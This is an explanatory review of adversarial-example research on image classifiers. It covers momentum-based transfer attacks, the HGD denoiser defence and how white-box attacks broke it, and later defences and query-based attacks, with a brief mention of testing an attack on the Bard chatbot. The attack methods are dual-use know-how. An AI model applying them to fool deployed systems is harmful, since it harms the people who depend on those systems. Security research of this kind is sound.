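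This is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure whether attacks entered or escaped a pocket. Later work also complicates this explanation. Taking the sign of the gradient fixes the length of each step, even near a peak, where the gradient shrinks towards zero. Tao and colleagues argued in 2026 that sign-based attacks therefore tend to overshoot and oscillate instead of settling, with or without momentum. When they made MI-FGSM's steps shrink over time, its success rate on Inception v3 rose from 36.3% to 41.3%. So MI-FGSM had not simply been reaching the best peaks, although the improvement was fairly small.

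Dong and colleagues measured how steady the attack's direction was by computing the cosine similarity between successive perturbations, which is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Averaged over 1,000 images, the similarity was higher for MI-FGSM than for I-FGSM. *Enhancing Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Spatial Momentum* (2022) also reports that momentum steadied the gradients.

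The measurement could hardly have come out otherwise, because two successive running sums share all but one of their terms. Even if every new gradient were at right angles to all the earlier ones, and all had the same length, the ninth and tenth sums would have a cosine similarity of √(9/10), or about 0.95. The result confirms that the attack follows its formula, but it can't show that steadiness makes the images transfer.

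Better evidence comes from attacks that collect gradients in other ways. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum* (2021) observes that the momentum attacks it studied all combine gradients from several points, and that all of them transfer better than I-FGSM, which uses only the current point. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization* (2022) notes that MI-FGSM has few earlier gradients to accumulate in its first few steps, and fills the running sum beforehand by running the attack for a few steps. Zhang and colleagues tested this and found that it raised MI-FGSM's average success from 55.6% to 60.7%. When they instead filled the sum with gradients from randomly chosen points around the image, success rose to 64.4%.

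Random points have no direction of travel, so it is hard to explain that last result as an attack rolling past obstacles. The result suggests that much of the benefit comes from averaging. A gradient at one point reflects both features that many networks share and quirks of the source network there. Adding gradients from several points would tend to cancel the quirks. Huang's random distortions may have worked for the same reason.

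Dong and colleagues also mention briefly that steadier directions make the overall perturbation larger, which might itself help. Under I-FGSM, a pixel can move back and forth and finish near where it started, as the first number in the example above did when it returned to 100 after two steps. Under MI-FGSM, more pixels end up close to the maximum change per pixel, which is the same for both attacks.

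*Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (Tao, Long and colleagues, 2025) gives some support for this. It compared the two attacks at a budget of 8, using images made on ResNet-34. Momentum raised success on Inception v3 from 20.6% to 36.8%. It also raised the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how much a set of images differs statistically from the originals, from 11.7 to 30.3. Momentum therefore improved transfer but made the changes to the pictures more noticeable.

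But size can't be the whole explanation. FGSM already changes every number by the full budget, so no attack under the same limit can make a larger perturbation, yet FGSM fooled Inception v4 on 28.2% of images and MI-FGSM on 48.8%. In the paper's appendix, the limit applies instead to the perturbation's overall size, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The one-step attack uses the entire allowance, so the momentum version's ten shorter steps cannot add up to more. The momentum version still succeeded on 67.6% of images, compared with 41.0% for the one-step attack. In the 2025 results, too, larger perturbations did not always transfer better. Of two later attacks, RAP altered the images more than PGN but fooled Inception v3 less often (50.3% against 59.5%). Larger perturbations probably account for some of momentum's lead over I-FGSM, but it isn't clear how much, because none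 of these studies compared the two attacks at equal overall size.

Researchers have since proposed more theoretical accounts. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2020) studies interactions, or how much the effect of changing one part of the image depends on changes to other parts. It gives a proof that momentum produces perturbations with weaker interactions than the plain iterative attack does, and links weak interactions to better transfer. The proof concerns a simplified attack that averages raw gradients and omits the sign function, so it does not cover MI-FGSM exactly. Other researchers aim for flat maxima, regions where the loss stays high even if the image shifts a little. They hope a broad plateau on one network will overlap with a high region on another, where a narrow spike would not. This idea fits well with averaging over nearby points,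 but it is also unsettled. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) warns that apparent flatness can mislead, and says there was no theoretical evidence yet on how correcting for this would affect transfer.

Of these explanations, averaging over several points has held up best, and larger perturbations probably contributed too. Escape from poor maxima is still a reasonable explanation, but nobody has confirmed it directly.

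### Making an adversarial example as a kind of training

Dong and colleagues end their paper by comparing an attack to the training of a model, which connects the two halves of their method. Training adjusts a model's parameters to fit a set of examples, and the test is whether the model also works on examples it has not seen. An attack adjusts an image's pixels to fool a set of networks, and the test is whether the image also fools a network outside that set. The networks correspond to training data, and transfer corresponds to generalisation. On this view, an ensemble helps for the same reason that more data helps, and when I-FGSM's images transfer less well after extra steps, it looks like overfitting from training for too long.

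The paper predicted that other techniques for improving generalisation would also work for attacks, and many later attacks have borrowed from neural network training, including the shrinking step sizes used by Tao and colleagues. In their 2026 measurements, the best of the newer attacks fooled Inception v3 on 99.1% of images made using ResNet-50, compared with 36.3% for MI-FGSM.

The analogy with training a model explains the ensemble better than it explains momentum, which Dong and colleagues introduce as a way to speed up optimisation. It also assumes that the unseen network resembles the ones in the set. Models are usually trained on thousands or millions of examples of the same sort as the test data, whereas the Tsinghua team had eight networks. The attack's success rate fell from as much as 87.9% to between 23% and 40% when the held-out network had gone through ensemble adversarial training,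 much as a model trained on photographs may do badly on drawings.

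## How did the winning defence work, and what happened when it was attacked directly?

The Tsinghua team's defence used a second neural network, called a high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD), to clean up each image before classification. Other researchers had already tried to remove adversarial changes with blurring filters, JPEG compression and denoising networks. HGD's main new idea was to judge a cleaned image by how the classifier responded to it, instead of by how closely its pixels matched the original.

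### From clean pixels to clean features

The denoiser D receives an altered image x′ and estimates the perturbation in it. Subtracting the estimate gives the cleaned image x̂:

x̂ = x′ − D(x′)

Liao and colleagues first tried an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. It lost too much fine detail, and placing it in front of Inception v3 cut accuracy on clean photographs from 76.7% to 58.3%. They then switched to a U-net, which also shrinks the image in stages and enlarges it again, but has connections that carry detail from each shrinking stage directly to the enlarging stage of the same size. Its task was also simpler, because it predicted only the noise rather than the whole photograph. Clean accuracy recovered to 75.3%.

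At first they trained the U-net in the standard way, to make the cleaned image match the original x pixel by pixel:

L = ‖x̂ − x‖₁

This removed most of the noise but barely changed the classifier's accuracy. On attacked images with ε = 16, the average distance from the clean photograph fell from 0.0437 to 0.0164, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Inception v3 classified 13.8% of the cleaned images correctly, slightly fewer than the 14.4% with no defence. The autoencoder left more than twice as much noise, but accuracy with it was 36.7%.

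To find out why, the researchers followed 30 attacked images through the classifier and measured how far each layer's output was from its output on the clean photograph. After pixel-level cleaning, the difference started small and grew from layer to layer. By the top layer, it was nearly as large as for the uncleaned image and much larger than for a photograph with random noise. They call this the error amplification effect.

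The linear model behind FGSM gives some idea of how this can happen. In that model, moving 100,000 inputs slightly in the harmful direction shifted the total by 1,000. If a denoiser removes 60% of each change and the rest still points the same way, the total shifts by 400. Random changes of the same size as those left would typically shift it by about 1.3. Training a denoiser on pixels does not push it to remove the harmful part of the noise in particular.

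HGD keeps the U-net and changes the loss:

L = ‖f_l(x̂) − f_l(x)‖₁

Here f_l(x) is the output of layer l of the classifier for input x. The classifier's parameters stay fixed, and training adjusts only the denoiser. The feature-guided version compares outputs at the last convolutional layer, just before the classifier computes a score for each category, and the logit-guided version compares the scores themselves. Neither version requires correct labels, because the classifier's output for the clean photograph serves as the target. A third version did use labels, and trained the denoiser directly on the classifier's errors.

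The table shows Inception v3's accuracy under each defence. Half of the attacks in the middle columns used Inception v3 alone, and the other half used it with two other networks.

| Defence | Clean | Built on Inception v3, ε = 4 | Built on Inception v3, ε = 16 | Built on Inception v4, ε = 4 | Built on Inception v4, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 14.5% | 14.4% | 61.2% | 41.0% |
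| U-net trained on pixels | 75.3% | 20.0% | 13.8% | 67.5% | 55.7% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 76.9% | 69.8% | 58.0% | 72.4% | 62.0% |
| HGD, feature-guided | 76.1% | 73.7% | 67.4% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| HGD, logit-guided | 76.2% | 75.2% | 69.2% | 75.1% | 72.2% |
| HGD, label-guided | 74.9% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 74.5% | 71.1% |

Changing the loss function while keeping the same U-net raised accuracy at ε = 16 from 13.8% to 69.2%. HGD also beat ensemble adversarial training by about ten percentage points at the same ε.

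It was cheap as well. The team took 30,000 photographs, attacked each in seven ways and trained for fewer than 30 passes over the resulting 210,000 images, or at most 6.3 million image views. Ensemble adversarial training had used 1.2 million photographs for about 200 passes, which is 240 million views. (The comparison flatters HGD a little, because it starts from a classifier that somebody else has already trained.)

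The denoiser also worked with networks and categories that were not used in its training. When the team put the denoiser trained with Inception v3 in front of a ResNet, accuracy on the middle-column attacks at ε = 16 rose from 38.4% to 71.7%, close to the 72.9% from a denoiser trained for the ResNet itself. Another denoiser, trained on 750 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, raised accuracy on the remaining 250 from 15.3% to 65.7%.

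The name "denoiser" is slightly misleading. The logit-guided version produced images with more pixel noise than the attacked images it received. It removed much of the adversarial perturbation, but it also added changes of its own that pushed the classifier back towards the right answer. Liao and colleagues suggest thinking of it as an "anti-adversarial transformer".

The two kinds of attack tested in the table's middle columns were also among the seven used for training, so only the photographs were new. The Inception v4 columns are a fairer test because the denoiser had never trained on attacks from that network, though the methods were still FGSM and its iterative version. Liao and colleagues also built attacks on five networks at once, and report that HGD again did much better than ensemble adversarial training.

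### The contest entry

For the contest, the team used a separate feature-guided denoiser for each of four classifiers: a ResNet, a ResNeXt and two networks that had been through ensemble adversarial training. The entry averaged the classifiers' logits and chose the label with the highest score.

The team trained the denoisers on 14 kinds of attack, all at the contest's maximum budget of 16. Most were iterative attacks on several networks at once. Kurakin and colleagues report 20,000 training photographs, fewer than in the paper's own experiments. The finished entry took about 50 seconds per batch of 100 images, compared with 86 to 127 seconds for the next four teams.

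The entry combined denoising, adversarial training and an ensemble, and the contest score can't show how much each contributed. HGD's results on a single classifier suggest that the denoisers contributed a good deal to the defence.

The team then released its code and trained networks as TSAIL's *Guided-Denoise*. This was good scientific practice, and it made it easy for anyone to try attacking the defence.

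### Attacking the denoiser and classifier together

All the attacks so far had one thing in common. Whoever built them used the gradient of a classifier with no denoiser in front of it:

∇ₓ J(f(x), y)

But a denoiser is an ordinary neural network, and so is a classifier. Connected end to end they form one longer network, and standard software can compute the gradient through both:

∇ₓ J(f(x − D(x)), y)

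An attacker who uses the first formula searches for changes that fool the classifier, but the denoiser then undoes them. The second formula makes the attacker search for changes that still fool the classifier after denoising, and nothing in HGD's training loss rules these out.

In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018), Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's sister laboratory in London, tested HGD against both kinds of attack. They picked it partly because it had won the contest. With a budget of only 2, the defended classifier still got 75% of images right when the attack was built on the undefended classifier, close to its accuracy on clean photographs, but got none right when the attack was built on the whole system.

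Athalye and Carlini (2018) reached the same result in April, using the team's own released code. Their paper, *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested the two defences at that year's CVPR, one of the main computer vision conferences, that claimed to withstand white-box attacks. They applied projected gradient descent (PGD), essentially I-FGSM from a random starting point inside the budget, to HGD "with no modification". Accuracy fell to 0% at ε = 4. The attack also succeeded every time when they tried to produce a specific wrong label.

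| Test of HGD | Attack built on | ε | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | Classifier only | 16 | 69.2% |
| Liao and colleagues | Classifier only | 4 | 75.2% |
| Uesato and colleagues | Classifier only | 2 | 75% |
| Uesato and colleagues | Denoiser and classifier | 2 | 0% |
| Athalye and Carlini | Denoiser and classifier | 4 | 0% |

The critics allowed much smaller changes than the original tests did, so a larger budget can't explain the collapse. The two DeepMind results are the cleanest comparison because they use the same budget.

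Uesato and colleagues define the *obscurity* of a defence, relative to a given attack, as the damage that the worst possible attack could do minus the damage that the given attack does. Nobody can compute the worst-case damage exactly, but any stronger attack gives a lower limit on it. For HGD, the obscurity was at least 75 percentage points, the largest figure they could have found given its starting accuracy. They found 35 points for the contest runner-up's defence, random resizing and padding, as its accuracy fell from 36% to about 1%.

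HGD was also among the easiest defences to break. Some of the others contained steps with no usable gradient, so the DeepMind team had to estimate one by nudging the image in random directions and watching how the output changed. HGD's gradients were usable, but nobody had yet followed them through the denoiser to attack it.

Gu and Rigazio had already tried putting an autoencoder in front of a digit classifier in 2014, as Uesato and colleagues point out. The autoencoder stopped attackers who didn't know about it, but attackers who did could fool the combined network more easily than the original classifier. Liao and colleagues cite the same paper as the first use of denoising autoencoders for defence, and criticise it for dealing only with small, simple images.

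Neither group of critics reports a separate result for the four-network contest entry. Athalye and Carlini describe their target as a denoiser in front of a standard classifier, and Uesato and colleagues deliberately tested each defence's central idea without added components. The contest entry might have been slightly more robust, because two of its classifiers had some adversarial training. But it is also differentiable from end to end, and white-box iterative attacks had already defeated that kind of training on its own, so there is little reason to expect a large improvement.

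### The dispute over oblivious attacks

Liao and colleagues had described their middle-column tests as white-box, by which they meant that the attacker builds the attack on the protected classifier without taking the denoiser into account. They knew this definition was unusual, and noted in a footnote that in Carlini and Wagner's terminology the tests "should be called oblivious attacks", meaning attacks by someone unaware that a defence is present.

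They also argued that there was no need to worry too much, because attackers rarely get hold of a working system's parameters, which makes black-box defence the more useful kind. The contest organisers, Kurakin and colleagues, partly agreed, and cite the Tsinghua win as a demonstration that denoising can be effective in practice against black-box attacks.

Athalye and Carlini answered that security against oblivious attacks "is not useful". According to the note, Carlini and Wagner had defined the category only to show that some defences failed even against an extremely weak attacker. Athalye and Carlini added that any serious attacker would consider that a defence might be in place and try to get round it, and that plenty of earlier defences already passed the oblivious test.

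Their best point is that a "black-box" attacker, who lacks the parameters, may still know what *kind* of defence is running. HGD's method, for example, was in a published paper. Such an attacker could train their own denoiser, attack it together with a public classifier, and hope the result transfers to the real system. The attackers in the 2017 contest couldn't do this, because nobody had seen HGD yet.

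The evidence on white-box attacks is one-sided. The HGD paper's abstract claims that the method makes a classifier more robust to them, but two independent teams reduced its accuracy to zero with a standard method. A footnote doesn't justify a claim in the abstract. The version the team posted in May 2018, a month after the Athalye and Carlini note, still includes the claim and doesn't cite either critique. The team may simply have posted the conference text, which would have been final by then.

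Whether HGD resists black-box attacks is harder to settle. It did well against images made on Inception v4 and beat 106 other entries in a contest with many black-box attacks. Even Uesato and colleagues, who call much of the reported progress on white-box robustness "illusory", list HGD as an example of real progress against black-box attacks. Athalye and Carlini say that in their experience, defences that fail against white-box attacks tend to fail against black-box ones too. Their opinion is informed, since they had broken many defences, but they ran no black-box test on HGD.

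None of these results cover an attacker who knows the method but not the parameters, which is the attacker a company using HGD would most need to consider. The closest evidence from the contest counts against HGD, because at least one attack that couldn't have been designed with HGD in mind cut its accuracy to 12%. Later transfer attacks, including some from Zhu's group, used HGD as a target and are more direct evidence. A company that installed the released networks unchanged would have been even more vulnerable, because every attacker would have had the parameters.

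Liao and colleagues were right that black-box attacks are the more common threat, but they wrongly treated oblivious attacks as a fair sample of them. Their evidence supports only the narrower claim that in 2017 HGD was very good at resisting attacks made for undefended or differently defended networks, which was what the contest required.

The wider claim persisted for a while after the critiques. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences*, a survey from October 2018, says that Liao and colleagues introduced HGD to make a classifier "immune against white-box and black-box adversarial attacks", and its description of the method mentions no failure. A few lines earlier, it reports that white-box attacks badly weakened a similar defence called MagNet.

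Denoising could still be part of an effective defence. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2019), by a different team, put denoising steps inside the classifier and combined them with adversarial training, so that the network learned to cope with attacks on the complete system. The network kept 42.6% accuracy under a white-box attack of 2,000 steps. The method also won the defence track of a 2018 contest, with credit for 50.6% of images. The scoring was much harsher than in the 2017 contest, because a network got credit for an image only if it withstood all 48 attackers.

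### What the group tried next

Zhu's group kept working on defences, with Pang Tianyu as first author on most of the papers. One paper, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, starts from a different weakness in the contest entry than the one critics had exposed. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) name HGD as an example of an ensemble whose members were trained separately. Networks trained that way tend to end up similar, so an image that fools one may fool them all.

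Their remedy was to train the members together and reward them for disagreeing, but only about wrong labels. Suppose two networks each give a photograph of a dog a 70% probability of being a dog. If both put the other 30% on "cat", an attacker who pushes the image towards "cat" makes progress against both. If one puts it on "truck" instead, the same push should help less against that network.

To measure this, Pang and colleagues take each network's probabilities for the wrong labels, scale them to a vector of length 1, and place the vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix M. The diversity of the ensemble is

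diversity = det(MᵀM)

For two networks this equals 1 − cos²θ, where θ is the angle between their vectors. It is 0 if both favour the same wrong labels in the same proportions (as with "cat" and "cat") and 1 if they have no wrong label in common. The training loss for K networks with predictions F₁ to F_K is

J(F₁(x), y) + … + J(F_K(x), y) − α · H(F) − β · log(diversity)

where F is the average prediction and H(F) is its entropy, which is larger when the probability is more spread out. The constants α and β set how much each part counts. The entropy term looks like an extra, but the method needs it. Pang and colleagues prove that without it the best solution is for every network to put all its probability on the correct label, exactly as in ordinary training, and then there are no wrong-label probabilities left to make diverse.

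They tested an ensemble of three small networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories. Under PGD with a budget of about 5 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, accuracy was 6.6% with ordinary training and 30.4% with the diversity terms. Under MI-FGSM, it rose from 7.4% to 35.9%. Accuracy on clean images rose very slightly. The gain was smaller on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories. Under PGD at half that budget, accuracy rose from 11.7% to 18.3%.

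These attacks were white-box, with gradients taken through the whole ensemble, so the testing was stricter than for HGD. The results still call for caution, because PGD and MI-FGSM ran for only ten steps and an attack can only set an upper limit on a defence's robustness. Adding diversity also helped less when the networks had adversarial training. Under PGD at the same budget of 5, adversarial training alone gave 32.8%, and adding diversity raised this to 36.2%, a gain of 3.4 points compared with almost 24 without adversarial training. Pang and colleagues say that at larger budgets neither their method nor any existing defence could prevent errors under white-box attack.

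For those larger budgets they suggested detecting adversarial images and refusing to classify them. In *Adversarially Robust Machine Learning*, a talk from about 2021, Pang describes a method the group had already developed for this in 2018. It trains a classifier on reversed labels, with 0 for the correct category and an equal share for each of the others, and then flips the sign of its scores. The network then spreads its leftover probability evenly over the wrong labels. An adversarial image tends to disturb that even spread, which lets a detector flag the image, and an attacker has to change the image more to restore the spread.

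Another line of work in the talk fixes a central point for each category in advance, with the points as far apart as possible, and trains the network to place each image near the right one. The slides for the later version report results under "adaptive attacks", which are designed with the defence in mind. *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Controlling Gradient Leaking on Embedded Manifolds*, a 2020 paper by Li, Cheng and colleagues from the same group, offers a new hypothesis about why adversarial examples exist and builds a defence on it. The paper describes the question of why they exist as still largely open.

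### Back to adversarial training

In a slide from his talk, Pang says defence research had "converged" mainly on adversarial training, with various additions. It worked in practice, held up to some extent against adaptive attacks, and was behind the top entries in several contests. He also lists certified defences, which come with a mathematical guarantee, but considers them less effective so far.

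DeepMind's 2018 tests had supported the same conclusion. Besides HGD and the other defences, Uesato and colleagues attacked a network trained on PGD examples from CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was 47% under a gradient attack at ε = 8. Their gradient-free method, which had broken defences that hid their gradients, was no more effective against this network. It left accuracy at 51% and found an error that PGD had missed on only 0.2% of images. Of the defences they tested, only this one kept its original score.

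Pang, Zhu and others then studied adversarial training itself, and found that small differences in settings could change which method appeared better. Three papers had compared plain PGD training with a variant called TRADES. The first and third found TRADES better, while the second found the opposite. The results differed because of weight decay, a routine setting that keeps a network's parameters small. The first paper used 0.0002 for both methods and the third used 0.0005 for both, but the second used 0.0005 for PGD training and 0.0002 for TRADES. In ordinary training, a difference like that would hardly matter.

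Neither the 2019 ensemble paper nor Pang's talk gives HGD's failure against the 2018 attacks as a reason for the move to adversarial training or any other later work. The HGD team certainly knew about the attacks, since Athalye and Carlini thank Liao for discussing the defence, and Uesato and colleagues thank both Liao and Liang. The ensemble paper even calls combining strengthened networks, as HGD's entry did, a "practically effective strategy".

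The timing doesn't fit neatly either. The first paper on fixed central points appeared at a conference in summer 2018, so Pang and Zhu had presumably finished it before the April note came out. The people had changed too, as none of the five group defence papers covered in Pang's talk has Liao, Liang or Hu as an author. If HGD came mainly from Hu's side of the team, as the author order suggests, Zhu's group may have been continuing with its own ideas more than changing its mind about denoising. Dong's doctoral thesis under Zhu, *Adversarial Attacks and Robustness Evaluation in Deep Learning* (2021), concentrated on the attack side of the contest, though Hu sat on its examining committee.

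A simpler explanation is that the whole field changed. After 2018, it was hard to take a defence seriously if it had only been tested against oblivious attacks, and adversarial training was one of the few methods that withstood stronger ones. HGD's failure was part of that shift, along with the failures of many other defences.

Pang notes in his slides that progress in adversarial training had slowed since 2018, and he proposes two ways forward. One is to let an adversarially trained network reject suspicious images. The other is to purify images at test time with an additional model, which is close to what HGD was designed to do in 2017.

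## What did the group do next on black-box attacks?

While Pang worked mainly on defences, Dong Yinpeng continued with attacks. Three papers mark the main steps. Dong and Zhu co-wrote all three, Pang co-wrote the first two, and neither Liao nor Hu is an author of any. Each paper addresses a different weakness that remained after the contest: transfer attacks did badly against defended networks, query attacks needed hundreds or thousands of queries per image, and attacks on several networks at once simply averaged them.

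### Attacking many shifted copies

Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, investigated why defended networks resist transferred attacks. They drew attention maps, which highlight the parts of a photograph that a network relies on for its answer. The maps of three ordinary networks looked alike, but those of four defended ones, including HGD, looked different. They reasoned that an attack optimised on an ordinary network concentrates on the regions that network uses and can miss those a defended network uses.

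Their remedy was to look for a perturbation that works on many slightly shifted copies of the image at once. Let Tᵢⱼ(x′) be the altered image moved by i pixels in one direction and j in the other, and let wᵢⱼ be a weight that is smaller for larger shifts. The attack tries to solve

max over x′ of Σ wᵢⱼ · J(Tᵢⱼ(x′), y), with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

Shifting an image by up to seven pixels each way gives 15 × 15 = 225 copies, and computing a gradient for each would require 225 times as much computation at every step. The paper describes a shortcut that needs only one gradient per step.

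The gradient for a shifted copy has to move back by the same amount before the attack adds it to the others, so that each entry lines up with the right pixel. Dong and colleagues assume that the gradient itself hardly changes when the image moves by a few pixels. All 225 gradients are then the same grid of numbers, and the sum is that one grid moved back by 225 different amounts. Adding up weighted, shifted copies of a grid is a convolution:

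Σ wᵢⱼ · T₋ᵢ₋ⱼ(∇ₓJ(x′, y)) = W ∗ ∇ₓJ(x′, y)

where W, the kernel, is a 15 × 15 table of the weights. In effect the attack blurs the gradient before taking its sign. Suppose a row of the gradient reads +4, −1, +3 and the weights are ¼, ½, ¼. The middle entry becomes 1 − 0.5 + 0.75 = +1.25, so that pixel value now goes up with its neighbours instead of down on its own. The perturbation comes out as smooth patches rather than fine-grained noise.

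There is a gap in this derivation. Dong and colleagues justify their assumption by translation invariance, the property that a network recognises an object wherever it is in the picture. They show that the average loss changed smoothly and only slightly as images moved by up to 10 pixels. But if the loss were exactly the same for every shift, the gradient would move with the image, and moving it back would give the original gradient 225 times, with no blurring. The shortcut requires the gradient to stay in place while the image moves, and measuring the loss can't confirm that.

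In *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) compared more than 30 methods. They chose to shift the images themselves because this worked better than blurring the gradient. Blurring clearly helps too, but perhaps for a different reason. Smooth patches may survive denoising, resizing and compression better than fine-grained noise.

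The test drew heavily on the contest. Dong and colleagues used 1,000 of its images and attacked its three top-ranked defences: HGD, the runner-up's random resizing and padding, and the third-placed entry. The other five targets were three networks with ensemble adversarial training and two methods that clean up the image first. The team built its images on four undefended networks, with the averaged logits from the MI-FGSM paper, a perturbation budget of 16 and 10 steps for the iterative attacks. These are the success rates, with the averages calculated from the paper's results:

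| Attack | HGD | HGD, smoothed gradient | Average of eight defences | Average, smoothed gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 4.9% | 29.9% | 21% | 36% |
| MI-FGSM | 38.6% | 73.3% | 46% | 73% |
| Diverse inputs (DIM) | 57.7% | 82.6% | 62% | 82% |

Part of the credit for the paper's headline result, the 82% average, belongs to Xie and colleagues, who developed the diverse inputs method. It randomly resizes the image and pads its edges before computing each gradient. Xie was also first author of the paper on the runner-up's defence, which uses the same operation to protect a classifier. Smoothing added 20 points to the diverse inputs attack and 27 points to MI-FGSM.

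These results largely answer the question the 2018 critiques left open, whether HGD at least resists black-box attacks. An attack built only on undefended networks, without using HGD's method or parameters, fooled HGD on more than four in five images. Two of HGD's designers, Dong and Pang, helped develop the attack, and their paper concludes that current defences are "far from real security". The results slightly favour the attack because the team chose the kernel size after measuring success against five of the eight defences, including HGD, which a real attacker without queries could not do. But success levelled off once the kernel reached 15 × 15, so the exact choice probably mattered little.

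### Saving queries with a borrowed gradient

The contest did not allow queries. Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, turned to an attacker who can send images to the target and observe its loss. This attacker can estimate the gradient from random nudges to the image, as the DeepMind team had done in 2018:

ĝ = (1/q) Σ [ (J(x + σuᵢ, y) − J(x, y)) / σ ] · uᵢ

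Here u₁ to u_q are random directions of length 1 and σ is a small number. The method is wasteful because an ImageNet photograph consists of about 270,000 numbers, and 50 random directions cover very little of a space with that many dimensions.

The team's method, called P-RGF, tilts the random directions towards v, the gradient of a substitute network that the attacker does have:

uᵢ = √λ · v + √(1 − λ) · rᵢ

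where rᵢ is a random direction at right angles to v. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far the attack trusts the substitute. The best value depends on α, the cosine similarity between the substitute's gradient and the target's. The attacker can estimate α with a few extra queries, and Cheng and colleagues derive a formula for the best λ from it. If D is the number of values in the image, the attack should use the substitute's gradient alone whenever

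α² ≥ (2q − 1) / (D + 2q − 2)

With 50 random directions and 270,000 values, this formula gives a similarity of only about 0.019, an angle about one degree short of a right angle. It implies that even the nearly perpendicular gradients Liu and colleagues had measured can be better guides than the random directions.

The experiments used 1,000 photographs from ImageNet's own validation set and ResNet-152 as the substitute. The limit applied to the perturbation's overall size and allowed a typical change of about 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. An attack failed if it used up 10,000 queries. The table gives the average number of queries for successful attacks:

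| Target | No prior | With prior | Coarse blocks | Coarse blocks and prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 1,309 | 745 | 910 | 649 |
| VGG-16 | 749 | 331 | 372 | 250 |
| ResNet-50 | 673 | 265 | 429 | 232 |

All of these attacks succeeded on at least 97.7% of images, so the prior saved queries rather than raising the success rate. The saving was largest, at 61%, for ResNet-50, a smaller relative of the substitute. "Coarse blocks" is an idea from Ilyas and colleagues, in which the random directions change blocks of pixels together instead of one at a time. This saves many queries by itself and reduces the prior's extra saving to between 29% and 46%.

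The prior also affected the success rate against defended networks, where attacks failed more often. It raised success from 19.5% to 60.4% against random resizing and padding. Against HGD, the prior alone raised success only from 50.3% to 51.4%, even though the team used the smoothed gradient from its translation-invariant attack. Coarse blocks raised success on HGD to 83.7%, and combining them with the prior raised it to 89.6%. HGD may be particularly weak against coarse patterns, since the team had trained it on FGSM and iterative attacks, which produce fine-grained noise.

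Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that Brunner and colleagues had already combined the two kinds of attack, using a substitute's gradient in a query attack that gets only labels from the target, and that another group had independently developed a similar method for general optimisation problems. Cheng and colleagues added the formula for λ, which mattered because with λ fixed at 0.5 the attack on ResNet-50 took 635 queries, hardly fewer than the 673 it took with no prior.

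This paper is less closely tied to the contest. Of the three defended models it attacks, one uses HGD and another uses the runner-up's method, but the paper presents these as published defences, not as contest entries. It cites MI-FGSM only as earlier work on transfer, and its own attack uses PGD without momentum.

Other researchers soon improved on the team's choice of prior. *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack* (2020) kept P-RGF but took the prior direction from an attack on the substitute's internal layers. This worked clearly better than using the translation-invariant momentum attack as the prior in every pairing tested.

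### Flat and close optima

The 2017 attack treated its eight networks as one by averaging their logits. In *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked what an attack should look for when it has access to only a few networks but is meant to fool others. The paper appeared at the 2024 ICLR machine-learning conference. Chen Huanran, of the Beijing Institute of Technology, did the work at Tsinghua. Dong and Zhu are the corresponding authors, and both also list an affiliation with RealAI.

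Let L be a loss for the attacker, which falls as a network becomes less sure of the correct label. For each network i, let pᵢ be the nearest point where L reaches a local minimum, which is an optimum for the attacker. Close to that point

L(x′) ≈ L(pᵢ) + ½ (x′ − pᵢ)ᵀ Hᵢ (x′ − pᵢ)

where the matrix Hᵢ, called the Hessian, describes how sharply the loss curves. Chen and colleagues argue that the first term leaves little room for improvement, because the local optima of neural networks tend to be about equally good. The second term is small if the surroundings are flat or if x′ is close to pᵢ. In one dimension, with a curvature of 2 and a distance of 3, it equals ½ × 2 × 3² = 9. Halving the curvature reduces it to 4.5, and halving the distance reduces it to 2.25. An image that lies in a flat region and close to every network's optimum is what they call a common weakness.

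To treat flatness and closeness as separate goals, they use the bound

average of (x′ − pᵢ)ᵀ Hᵢ (x′ − pᵢ) ≤ (average of ‖Hᵢ‖) × (average of ‖x′ − pᵢ‖²)

This argument requires curvature and distance to be uncorrelated across networks, which they assume but don't prove. The assumption could easily be wrong, since an adversarially trained network might have both a flatter loss and a more distant optimum than an ordinary one. The argument is therefore a reason to try the method, but it doesn't guarantee that the method works.

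The resulting Common Weakness Attack (CWA) has a part for each goal. For flatness, it moves the image slightly in the direction that makes the attack worse, then computes the improvement from there. This step comes from sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method by Foret and colleagues. For closeness, it takes a small step for each network in turn instead of averaging them. Chen and colleagues show that this favours points where the networks' gradients agree. They call the version with momentum MI-CWA.

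They tested CWA on the contest's 1,000-image dataset against 31 networks, again with 10 steps and a budget of 16. The source networks were four ordinary ResNets and two adversarially trained networks. MI-FGSM with averaged logits fooled HGD on 76.2% of images, and MI-CWA on 95.6%. Against XCiT-L12, a large adversarially trained network, the success rate rose from 19.8% to 71.7%. The method also worked on object detectors, which locate things in a picture, and the paper includes a small trial on Google's Bard chatbot. CWA needs twice as much computation per step as MI-FGSM, but it still did better with half as many steps.

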